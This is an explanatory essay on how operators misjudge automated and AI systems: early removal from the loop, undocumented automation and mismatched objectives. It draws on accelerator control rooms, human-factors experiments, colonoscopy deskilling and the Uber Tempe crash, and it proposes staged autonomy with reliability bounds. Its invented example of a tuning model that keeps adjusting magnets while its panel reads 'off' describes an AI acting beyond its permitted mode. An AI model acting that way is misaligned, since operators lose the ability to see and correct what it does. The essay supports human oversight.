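# How operators misjudge AI systems: early removal from the loop, undocumented automation and mismatched objectives

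## What operators need to know about an automated system, and three ways they get it wrong

In supervisory control, a person directs a machine through a computer that does the moment-to-moment work. The person, called the operator, sets a target, starts the automated system, watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. The computer reads the sensors and moves the valves, rudders or magnets. Pilots work this way with an autopilot, nurses with an infusion pump, and control room staff with most of a power station. Operators are distinct from the designers and developers who built the system, who are rarely present when it runs.

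Operators who supervise an automated system may misjudge what it is doing, fail to notice that it is acting at all, or misunderstand its goal. Psychologists had described much of this problem by the early 1980s, before modern artificial intelligence. Machine learning adds to the problem because a trained model learns its behaviour from data, so nobody has written out rules that an operator could look up.

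Particle accelerators serve as the example here. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) describes the work at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago, where a control room operator tunes the beam so that few particles stray from it and is the first to respond when an alarm sounds. *Humans in the loop* (Sundermier, 2025) reports that operators at SLAC, a national laboratory in California, work 8- to 12-hour shifts in front of rows of screens, making quick adjustments to keep the beam precise.

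In this invented example, an accelerator sends pulses of protons through a few dozen magnets to an experiment. A machine-learning model adjusts the currents in those magnets to raise beam intensity, the number of protons in each pulse. A panel in the control room offers three modes. In "off" the model does nothing; in "advise" it proposes a change, which an operator accepts or declines; in "act" it applies the change directly. The operators want as many protons as possible to reach the experiment and few to hit the walls of the beam pipe, where lost particles damage equipment and make it radioactive.

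Real laboratories are close to this. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 responses around a workshop of accelerator operators in September 2025. Of the respondents, 62% named autotuning algorithms, which adjust several settings at once towards a goal, as a driver of the next step in automation. Language models were still marginal in the responses, but they are already in use at the Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron in California with more than 230,000 process variables. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025) describes a system of language-model agents there that prepares and runs multi-stage procedures from a single typed request.

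### What the operator has to know

An operator who supervises the tuning model needs to know whether it is active, which mode it is in, which readings it takes in, which magnets it may move and how far, what quantity it raises or lowers, and what it will probably do next. Together, these make up the system state.

Operators can't read that state from a single dial. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, argues that across a whole facility, the meaning of a measurement depends on the technical configuration and the operating mode at the time. Suppose a magnet current in the invented control room slowly rises by two per cent. If the model is off, the likely cause is a drifting power supply, and someone should call a technician. If the model is in act mode, the rise may be a routine correction.

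The objective is harder to see than the mode. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a simple controller that holds a magnet current steady with a future system whose goal is to "maintain low losses in the Booster while maximizing beam power" (the Booster is one of Fermilab's accelerators). The first controller's objective is a number on the screen, but the second system has to trade losses against power, and somebody decided during development how much loss to accept for a given gain in power. An operator cannot work out that decision from the magnet currents alone.

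Operators also can't go and look at the beam. *Bridging the Gap Between Modern UX Design and Particle Accelerator Control Room* (2025) calls the interface their "central lens" on the machine. Fermilab's interface has grown incrementally since the 1980s, and Miceli and colleagues report that the control system behind it now manages over 500,000 devices, setpoints and readbacks. In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the general trend in interface design makes matters worse, because menus replace physical controls, automation becomes less visible, and people lose the link between what they do and what the system does.

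From training, displays and experience, the operator builds a mental model of how the system behaves and uses it to explain what has happened and predict what comes next. A misunderstanding is a gap between this model and the system's actual state. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) analyses a clear example, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, in terms of who knew what. In two of the machine's accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data, as the design allowed, and returned to the "data entry complete" state so fast that the machine did not register the correction. She believed the new values were in force, but the machine could still fire without having processed them, and the interface gave her no way to find out that it hadn't.

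Accidents revealed that gap, but many gaps cause no accident for a long time, because good results can't reveal a wrong mental model when a correct one would predict the same results. Suppose an operator in the invented control room believes that the tuning model keeps losses low, when it only raises intensity. When the machine is running stably, low losses and high intensity usually go together, since protons that don't hit the wall arrive. Weeks of good beam therefore fit her belief as well as the truth. The difference shows up when conditions change. At Fermilab, Miceli and colleagues write, the machine often drifts outside the range that experts defined for a controller, and an expert has to come in to measure and reset it.

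When a system works, operators also have little reason to ask how. In SLAC's *A day in the life of a human-in-the-loop engineer* (2024), an engineer named Hu sums up a common complaint about AI: "It typically works, but you don't know why." Even operators who understand a system can end up with outdated knowledge through no fault of their own. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, lists online learning and model updates among the characteristics that matter for loss of control. An operator who understood the tuning model in March may be wrong about it in May because a developer retrained it in April.

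### Levels, loops and awareness

Engineers grade automation by how much it does without a person. On one influential scale, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these adjacent levels differ in kind. They call a person "in the loop" if the system needs her approval to produce any output, and "on the loop" if the output comes by default and she can stop or alter it. The operator in the invented example is in the loop in advise mode and on the loop in act mode.

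An operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of the process because the system decides and acts. This depends more on what she knows than on what she can control, so she may still be able to veto the system's actions. Baum and Laux allow for this when they say that effective oversight requires both the right causal position and the capacities, information and authority to use it.

An automation level means little without its scale. Reimann and colleagues grade accelerators from 0, where operators set every current and voltage by hand, to 5, where routine operation needs no operator. At level 2, operators start autotuning routines; at level 3, the machine maintains its own performance under stable, predefined conditions. More than a third of the accelerators in their survey were at level 1, only the LHC reached level 4, and none reached 5. Two people independently rated each of two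 accelerators, and their ratings differed by a level in four of six comparisons. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons seem to include forecasts as well as the present state, but the raters were close enough to the machines to answer for them and still disagreed about how automated the machines were or would become.

A well-informed operator has what is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Hill and colleagues base Fermilab's interface rules on this account. For example, an operator sees the temperature rise in a radio-frequency cavity (a chamber whose electric field accelerates the beam), understands that the cavity is overheating, and expects an interlock to trip and stop the beam unless somebody acts. When part of the work is automated,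 she also needs to be aware of the automation itself. If she notices that a magnet current has changed but not that the tuning model changed it, she has only the first level of awareness.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI and security in critical infrastructure, lists it among the reasons an operator with formal authority may not have control during an incident. Automation bias differs from ignorance of the system, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) treats the opacity of complex machines as a separate source of accidents. An operator who distrusts an opaque system may still not know how it will respond to her next command.

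### Bainbridge's ironies

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating further, to leave people less to do, would be a disappointing remedy for such errors. Managers, designers and regulators had called for more automation after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Strauch sets out her argument in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows her title.

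"Ironies of Automation" starts from the premise that no system is free of failure. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which leaves the operator with the tasks they did not think of automating and any unforeseen faults. These are the hardest tasks in the plant, and they come up just after something has broken. They require skills the operator has not been practising, because the automation has been doing the work, so Bainbridge warns that "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". The operator's knowledge also decays, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the effect. An operator who must act quickly does so with minimal information.

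Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Visual attention to a screen deteriorates after about half an hour, so designers add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. The operator must also judge whether the automation makes good decisions, even though its owners installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator does. Bainbridge thought this task was impossible. She also thought that boring jobs with a lot of responsibility were among the worst for motivation.

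In the invented control room, an operator who tuned the magnets by hand every day last year may not have done so for five months. Then a power supply fails at night, the beam moves outside the conditions in the model's training data, and she has to take over the tuning.

Bainbridge argued from psychology and process control, and Strauch reports no experiment of her own. The 1,800 citations he counted in late 2016 show that her argument was influential, not that it was correct, though he also cites experimenters who found that people detect failures better when they control a system by hand than when they monitor it. The argument matters most where somebody has to take over. Bainbridge proposed automatic shutdown for systems that can stop without damage or instability, which usually includes accelerators but not aircraft in flight. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* says that protective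 functions must stay separate from normal control, so that they still work when the control system has helped to cause the fault. If the invented laboratory follows that rule, an operator's misjudgement will mostly waste beam time and wear out equipment.

### Three failures

The operator Bainbridge describes still knows that the automation exists and what it is for. Operators can lose track of these facts too, and they lose something different in each of the three failures.

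Black-boxing means taking the operator out of the loop before anyone has shown that the system is reliable, or before the operator can follow what it does and take over from it if necessary. The invented laboratory switches its tuning model from advising operators to acting on its own after two good weeks. A month later, the operator on shift knows that the model is running and is meant to raise beam intensity, but she can't explain why it has adjusted eleven magnets since midnight, and she couldn't restore the beam without it.

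Sneaky automation is a function that acts without being documented, announced or displayed. It need not be hidden intentionally. For example, a developer extends the tuning model to a second group of magnets but doesn't update the manual, and the model corrects these magnets even when the panel reads "off". The operator shifts the beam by hand, the beam drifts back, and she reports a faulty power supply. Her reasoning is sound, but she doesn't know that the model is also adjusting the magnets.

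Target mismatch is a difference between what the operator wants and what the developers trained the model to predict or optimise. Suppose they trained a tuning model to maximise the reading of an intensity monitor halfway down the beam line. An operator who can see every change the model makes, and could tune the machine herself, still takes the rising reading for success while protons are being lost between the monitor and the experiment. The mismatch becomes a misunderstanding only because she does not know about it; if she did, she could watch the losses downstream and hold the model back.

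The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure does not fix the others. A log of every magnet movement would immediately expose the hidden function. It would give the operator working with a black box something to study, but not the skill to take over. It would do little about the target mismatch, because it would show the model doing exactly what its developers had trained it to do. Failures can also combine, for example when a function that no display shows also has the wrong objective.

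The three names are descriptive labels. They do not appear in Miceli and colleagues' plan for Fermilab, although it deals with the same kind of control room. The plan's table of risks for models in operation has three entries: "Lack of visibility into model performance", "Difficult to use one-off expert systems" and "Unreliable operations of ML models". The plan addresses the first two with a standard hub where operators can observe, pause and resume models, and the third with a rule that staff document every model and launch it through one managed process. The entries are requirements for infrastructure, not reports of operators' errors. Even so, the first resembles black-boxing, and the documentation rule would catch much sneaky automation.

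The table doesn't cover target mismatch. In Fermilab's plan, machine and instrumentation experts work with an AI developer in an earlier phase to decide what a model should optimise. The operations department must agree on expectations for the model before the team prepares it for live use, but by then the developers have already chosen the metric and trained the model on it.

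## Removing the operator from the loop too early

Control rooms seldom take people out of the loop in a single decision. In the invented accelerator laboratory, beam intensity rose during the tuning model's two weeks in advise mode and the operators declined very few of its proposals, so the laboratory switched it to act mode. The operators were glad, because they were tired of clicking "accept". The takeover that went wrong five months later had its origins in those two weeks, although each step looked reasonable to the people who took it.

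### How two good weeks lead to a bad takeover

Suppose the model made 300 proposals in those two weeks and the operators declined 12. The good beam then resulted from both the model's proposals and the operators' decisions. In act mode, the model would have made those 12 changes.

Even 300 flawless proposals are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of one in a hundred. If a system goes wrong with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, which is 1% for 300 proposals. At that rate, a model that adjusts the magnets 50 times a day would go wrong every other day on average. The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble those of the fortnight. If the accelerator ran in one stable configuration throughout, the operators have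 not seen how the model handles a restart after maintenance.

Once the laboratory drops the approval step, the operator loses her main occasion for checking. In advise mode, she had to look at each proposal before answering it, and she also looked at the loss monitors so that she could answer sensibly. In act mode, nothing in her shift requires this. She can still open every reading, but she has other work, and a reading that was fine the last 200 times hardly seems worth checking again. She looks at the raw data less often and relies on the summary that intensity is up and no alarm has sounded.

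Her mental model then goes out of date because she rarely sees anything that would correct it. With a learned system, she had to build that model from experience, and Endsley notes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that people often build it wrongly. Her skill at tuning by hand fades over the same months, as Bainbridge predicted.

Then a power supply fails at night and she has to take over. She must notice the fault, find out where the model has left the magnets, decide what to do and do it by hand. She may be slow at every stage, or act quickly but wrongly, for instance by applying a correction that worked last year to magnets that have since moved.

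Endsley gives reasons to doubt that operators will notice when they are losing awareness and look harder. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's estimates of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. The survey collected drivers' opinions and didn't measure their awareness on the road. Endsley explains that both beliefs may be true at different times. Automation frees a driver to look around but also lets her mind wander, so her awareness becomes more variable, and she can't tell when it is low.

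Endsley calls the general pattern the automation conundrum: the more automation does and the more reliable it becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what matters and be able to take over. On this view, improving the system solves the problem only if the system becomes good enough to need no overseer.

### Too early for the system, or too early for the operator

An unproven system and an unprepared operator are separate problems, and a laboratory can have one without the other. For example, it might buy a tuning model that has run without trouble for five years on an identical machine elsewhere, and put it in act mode on the first morning. The operators would never have seen the model work, and testing it further would not prepare them. At another laboratory, operators who helped build a model may understand it well long before anyone has tried it in poor beam conditions. Training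 them further would not make the model safer. Rules for granting autonomy therefore have to cover both the system and the operators, and both need to be reassessed after a substantial retraining of the model.

Operators need time partly because failures in real plants depend on the circumstances. A model may be poor at restarts, or in the hour after a change of beam energy, and an operator who has seen a few such failures learns when to be suspicious. In experiments, failures usually occur at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when to expect it.

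### Experiments on monitoring and recovery

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested whether people notice automation failures. Participants in a simplified flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and handled faults. They had to catch any faults the routine missed. For some participants, the routine handled a constant 87.5% or 56.25% of faults. For others, it alternated between those rates every ten minutes.

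Participants whose automation varied in reliability caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those whose automation stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people monitored well. The failure to notice therefore depended on having other tasks, as operators nearly always do. It also depended on the automation being consistent, and a laboratory would stop checking its automation for that same reason.

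*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines how people recover when automation fails. Students made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. The system gave one of five levels of help: none, a recommendation, a choice it carried out if the student agreed, a choice it carried out unless the student objected, or full automation. Then the system failed and the students had to decide alone.

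Students who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others (the first level of awareness in Endsley's scheme) but understood them less well (the second level). Students at the intermediate levels of automation, who still took some part in the decisions, were less affected. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to a shift from working through information to passively receiving it. An operator in the same position could read every magnet current correctly and still not know what was wrong with the beam.

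By 2013 there were enough such experiments to combine. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which members of their group combined 18 studies and ranked automated systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it has more authority or takes over a later stage of the work. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. The hypothesis, called the "lumberjack effect" after the saying that taller trees fall harder, was that more automation would improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance when it fails.

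The meta-analysis measured this with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. The degree of automation correlated with routine performance at +0.51 (16 studies), with performance after the automation failed at −0.34 (9 studies), and with situation awareness at −0.29 (11 studies). Of the 11 studies of situation awareness, five showed a loss, four no effect and two a gain.

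The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. If that is right, the important step is automating the choice of action, and the invented laboratory took it earlier than it thought, because a model in advise mode already chooses the action and leaves the operator to agree. But only two of the six studies measured recovery, and members of the same research group ran both.

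These numbers also don't measure the size of the harm. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly and counted every other pair as a tie. A tau of −0.34 means that recovery tended to be worse with more automation, but the delays behind it could be half a second or half an hour.

### The lumberjack dispute

Only four of the 18 studies had no student participants. Jamieson and Skraaning examined those four separately in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. One study used airline pilots, one air traffic controllers, and two military personnel, in one case on tasks outside their expertise. With more automation, routine performance rose in one study, fell in one and did not change in two. Only the controller study measured recovery, and the meta-analysis had recorded no effect there.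 Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that designers of complex plants had little reason to rely on it.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reported an experiment in which eight licensed crews of three worked in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised procedure system helped them at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system, which took about half an hour and involved 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a block valve in its place. Later, a disturbance and then a reactor trip called on the relief system again, so the stuck valve could cool the plant too fast and lose coolant.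 The crews' measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, which had no detectable effect on their workload or on how they handled the failure. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have known less about the situation and handled the valve worse.

Wickens and his co-authors replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve had failed while the procedure system, whose automation the experimenters had varied, kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure, and eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. They also objected to the awareness measure, which asked operators how important various plant parameters were. An operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing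 whether the valve is open. They conceded, however, that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they called the evidence for such settings ambiguous.

Their remaining objection concerned the crews' own opinions. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked the operators how much out-of-the-loop difficulty they experienced, and the answers varied significantly with the degree of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) themselves labelled this result as support for the lumberjack model. They gave it little weight, since operators may rate a new system badly because it is unfamiliar or they dislike it.

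Unlike Wickens's group, Endsley accepted the stuck valve as a fair example of the failures operators meet. She agreed with the other criticisms and added some. All four scenarios involved a stuck valve, so the crews were unlikely to be surprised after the first. The awareness questions came at the end, when a crew might already have worked out what had happened. She also pointed to trends in the studies that Jamieson and Skraaning counted as support for their position. In the study of 20 air traffic controllers, participants did better with a conflict-detection aid than without it when it was reliable, and somewhat worse when it wasn't, though the second difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). In her view, the lumberjack effect is a matter of probability, so a few studies without it don't refute it.

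Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions against Wickens's group in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and later answered Endsley at length. When they added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments to increase statistical power, the effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and p = 0.70). Some crews never discovered the block valve, and others found it late or used it in one scenario but not the next, so the crews had not simply learned to use it. Jamieson and Skraaning also rejected a defense of the model based on probability. As they read it, the model predicts an effect of automation in general, so its defenders must either demonstrate the effect in realistic settings or restrict the claim.

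The student experiments mostly show what happens when the automation itself stops or errs, whereas the nuclear experiment shows how trained crews handle a fault in the plant while the automation keeps working. In the invented control room, the nuclear result is therefore the better guide when a power supply fails and the tuning model keeps running. The student experiments are more useful when the model itself starts moving magnets the wrong way. Neither covers an operator whose skills have gone unused for five months, because no participant worked with the automation for nearly that long.

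The rest of Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence is weaker than the main experiment. In an earlier study on another simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in the summary table of their slides, but according to another slide most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. In an exploratory study from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and the researchers searched the records for moments when operators were out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which operators were in the loop, and reported that they did not find the expected drop in performance. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. also found results in favour of automation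 in a complex control setting. Workload fell as the level of automation rose, in both normal and disrupted conditions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. Disrupted conditions are demanding for operators, but they do not necessarily involve a failure of the automation.

Endsley's side also relies on accidents as evidence. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013, and she has classed 58% of the cases in that review as awareness or out-of-the-loop problems. This is good evidence that experienced professionals can fall out of the loop, which a laboratory study of students cannot establish. It can't show that more automation makes accidents more likely overall, because nobody counts the flights on which automation prevented one.

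The safest reading is that the harm is real but its size in a professional control room is unknown. A null result from eight crews does not rule out a moderate effect. Still, a designer who applies the −0.90 to licensed operators goes well beyond the data.

### Skills that fade

The experiments above lasted hours, but skills fade over months or years. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

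If tuning an accelerator is similar, the operator who takes over at night will remember how to adjust a magnet but will have lost the sense of which one to adjust. A short practice session at the controls might not reveal this loss.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined how doctors who had become used to such a system worked without it. Four Polish centres had introduced one at the end of 2021 and afterwards used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before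 the introduction with unassisted examinations from the three months after.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After its introduction, when working without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for factors including the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

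The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to a period with or without AI. Anything else that changed at the centres around the end of 2021 could have contributed. The workload, for example, rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

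Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by scanning the picture less actively once they expected the system to mark what mattered. Forgetting and inattention need different remedies, but both would produce the same detection rates, so the study can't show which occurred. The distinction hardly matters to the patient, because a doctor who has stopped searching is out of the loop even if she could still search as well as ever.

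With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found unaided before the AI was introduced. That comparison has the same weaknesses, and a change in workload or patients would explain the lower rate at least as well as deskilling would. A stronger study would randomise doctors to periods of exposure to the AI and then test them without it on the same set of recordings.

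### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

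Uber originally put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other monitored the system and logged events for the developers. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, the company changed to one operator per car. The operator was now expected to watch the road, respond to the system's messages and tag events on a screen in the centre of the dashboard. She also no longer had a colleague who might notice where she was looking.

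The system detected Herzberg early and did not work out what she was.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down towards the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
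| 1.2 | Changes back to "bicycle", fully in the path; begins a one-second pause | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Takes hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's earlier movements when predicting its path, so it kept starting over as Herzberg walked steadily into the car's lane. Uber's developers had also not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked after the impact.

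Uber's developers deliberately built in a one-second pause because they were worried about false alarms that would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed its response for a second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act. The design depended on the operator most in that second, but the car gave no alert or other sign when it began. She had also received no warning in the preceding four seconds, while the system was changing its classification of an object ahead. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could not help because Uber disabled them whenever its system was driving.

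She was also not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and the NTSB found that she had looked away repeatedly throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Cameras in the car recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The NTSB thought that removing the second person had made this oversight even weaker.

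Uber switched to a single operator too early, before its system could deal with an ordinary event like a person crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It is harder to judge whether the switch also came too early for the operator. A phone is a more blatant distraction than anything in the monitoring experiments, and many people would have put it away. But Uber had given one person a long, repetitive monitoring job and a second task, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had shown 25 years earlier how badly people watch steady automation under such conditions. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it again put two people in each car.

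## When to let the system act alone, and how to keep operators able to take over

The invented laboratory, like Uber, gave up a safeguard in a single step. A safer plan gives the model more authority in stages. Before the trial starts, the laboratory writes down what it must know about the model and the operators to move to each stage, and what will return the model to an earlier one. It settles these conditions in advance because nobody will want to argue about them while the beam is running well.

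### Five stages of authority

In shadow operation, the tuning model receives live readings and logs the changes it would make, while the operators tune the beam themselves. A bad proposal does no harm at this stage. Operators can spot absurd proposals in the log, but they can't confirm that sensible-looking ones would work, because nobody sees how the beam would have responded.

With advice only, operators carry out by hand the proposals they agree with. With action after approval, the model makes each change once an operator accepts it, as in the invented panel's advise mode. With a veto, the panel announces each change, and the model makes it after perhaps a minute unless someone objects. In the last stage, the model acts alone within limits. For example, it might adjust only six of the magnets, by no more than half a per cent at a time, and only while the beam is stable. Anything outside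 those limits still needs approval.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | What sends the system back | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Proposals stay within safe magnet limits in all routine conditions, including restarts | Nothing lower exists; unsafe proposals keep it here | Where the model's choices differ from hers |
| Advice only | The beam does at least as well when operators follow the advice, and they can usually predict it | Operators often decline advice for good reasons | When the advice is poor, such as after a change of beam energy |
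| Action after approval | Enough clean trials for the agreed failure rate; operators catch wrong proposals planted as a test | Operators approve wrong changes, or approve faster than anyone could check | How the beam responds to the model's changes |
| Action with a veto | Operators stop bad changes within the delay during drills | A bad change goes through because nobody objected in time | How to follow changes she did not start |
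| Action alone within limits | To stay here: regular audits and successful takeover drills | A breach of the limits, a faulty sensor or a failed drill | How to take over, provided the laboratory schedules practice |

A substantial retraining sends the model back to shadow operation from any stage, though it may climb faster the second time.

The last column is easy to neglect because the operator's understanding doesn't produce numbers the way the model's performance does. The laboratory can test her understanding with little effort by having her write down, during shadow operation, what she expects the model to propose before she looks at the log. If her guesses are no better in the sixth week than in the first, she isn't ready to supervise the model, however well it performs.

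Fermilab has been cautious with online optimisation, in which software searches for better settings while the machine runs. Miceli and colleagues report that its beam scans using this method have largely stayed in development, with system experts supervising them.

### What a clean record proves

The 3/n bound that showed how little 300 flawless proposals prove can also set the length of a trial. Suppose the laboratory wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than once in 1,000 changes. It needs the n at which 0.999ⁿ, the chance of n clean trials, falls to 0.05:

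n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The 3 in the shortcut comes from ln 0.05, which is nearly −3, while ln(1 − p) is nearly −p for a small failure rate p. At 20 proposals a day, 3,000 clean trials take 150 days, but the laboratory gave its model two weeks.

The 3/n shortcut slightly overstates the upper bound on the failure rate when there are few trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from the shortcut.

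Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The same question applies to the tuning model's record. If the laboratory counts every change that raised intensity as a success, and nobody checked the loss monitors, the 3,000 trials may include unnoticed failures.

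A single failure lengthens testing considerably. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control software that learned by trial and error, uses a looser target: showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For the invented laboratory's target, one failure would raise the requirement from about 3,000 trials to about 4,700, and two would raise it to about 6,300, or 315 days. Somebody will then be tempted to argue that a failure shouldn't count, so the laboratory should define failure before testing starts.

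All these figures assume independent trials, and 20 proposals on the same day are rarely independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state and make another more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather.

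On an accelerator, the day's beam energy affects every proposal the model makes that day. In the extreme case, all of a day's proposals succeed or fail together. 150 days then count as only 150 trials, and the laboratory has shown only that fewer than 2% of days are bad.

Salako and Zhao also find that, in some scenarios, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than a record with some. A record with no failures may mean only that conditions stayed favourable throughout, whereas a few isolated failures suggest that the trials' outcomes did not all depend on the same conditions.

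The rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as proposals made in rare states. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes this point about patients of a particular age or sex. If only 30 of the 3,000 proposals followed a restart and all 30 went well, the model could still fail on one in ten such proposals. Another five months of steady running would hardly change this figure. The laboratory has to schedule more restarts during the trial or keep requiring approval for proposals that follow one.

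Each model update resets the trial count. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests can support a reliability claim only if they were run on the version of the software that the claim covers. If developers retrain the tuning model every 30 days, no version gets beyond 600 trials, so the laboratory can never show a failure rate below 0.5% this way.

The organization running a trial could freeze the model until the trial ends, or it could use earlier evidence of the model's reliability. *Safety Case Templates* describes a conservative form of Bayesian inference in which good prior evidence that a vehicle is reliable reduces the number of failure-free miles it must drive. Salako and Zhao, who work with the same kind of method, warn that an assessor who starts with too little confidence will eventually lose confidence even when the tests go well.

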